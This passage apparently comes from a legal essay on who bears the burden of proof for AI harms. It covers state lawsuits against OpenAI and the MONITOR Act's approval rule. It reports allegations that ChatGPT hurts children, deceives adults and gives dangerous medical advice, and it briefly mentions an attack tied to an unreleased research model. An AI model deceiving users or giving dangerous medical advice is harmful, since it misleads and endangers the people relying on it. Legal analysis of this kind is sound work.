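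Other states' suits against OpenAI concern harm after release. Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports Florida's claim that the company knowingly released and marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Boone counts at least eight states that have sued, alleging that the chatbot is hurting children and deceiving adults, for example with dangerous medical advice. A court may have to decide whether the chatbot's answers or something else in the user's life caused the harm. OpenAI has the conversations, but the user's family and doctor know far more about the rest of the user's life, so the argument from knowledge no longer supports placing the burden only on the developer.

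A reversed burden is therefore easier to defend for a developer's own tests than for its customers' use of a released model. A law that applied only to releases would not cover those tests. The MONITOR Act's approval rule, for example, applies to releases, and OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the attack.
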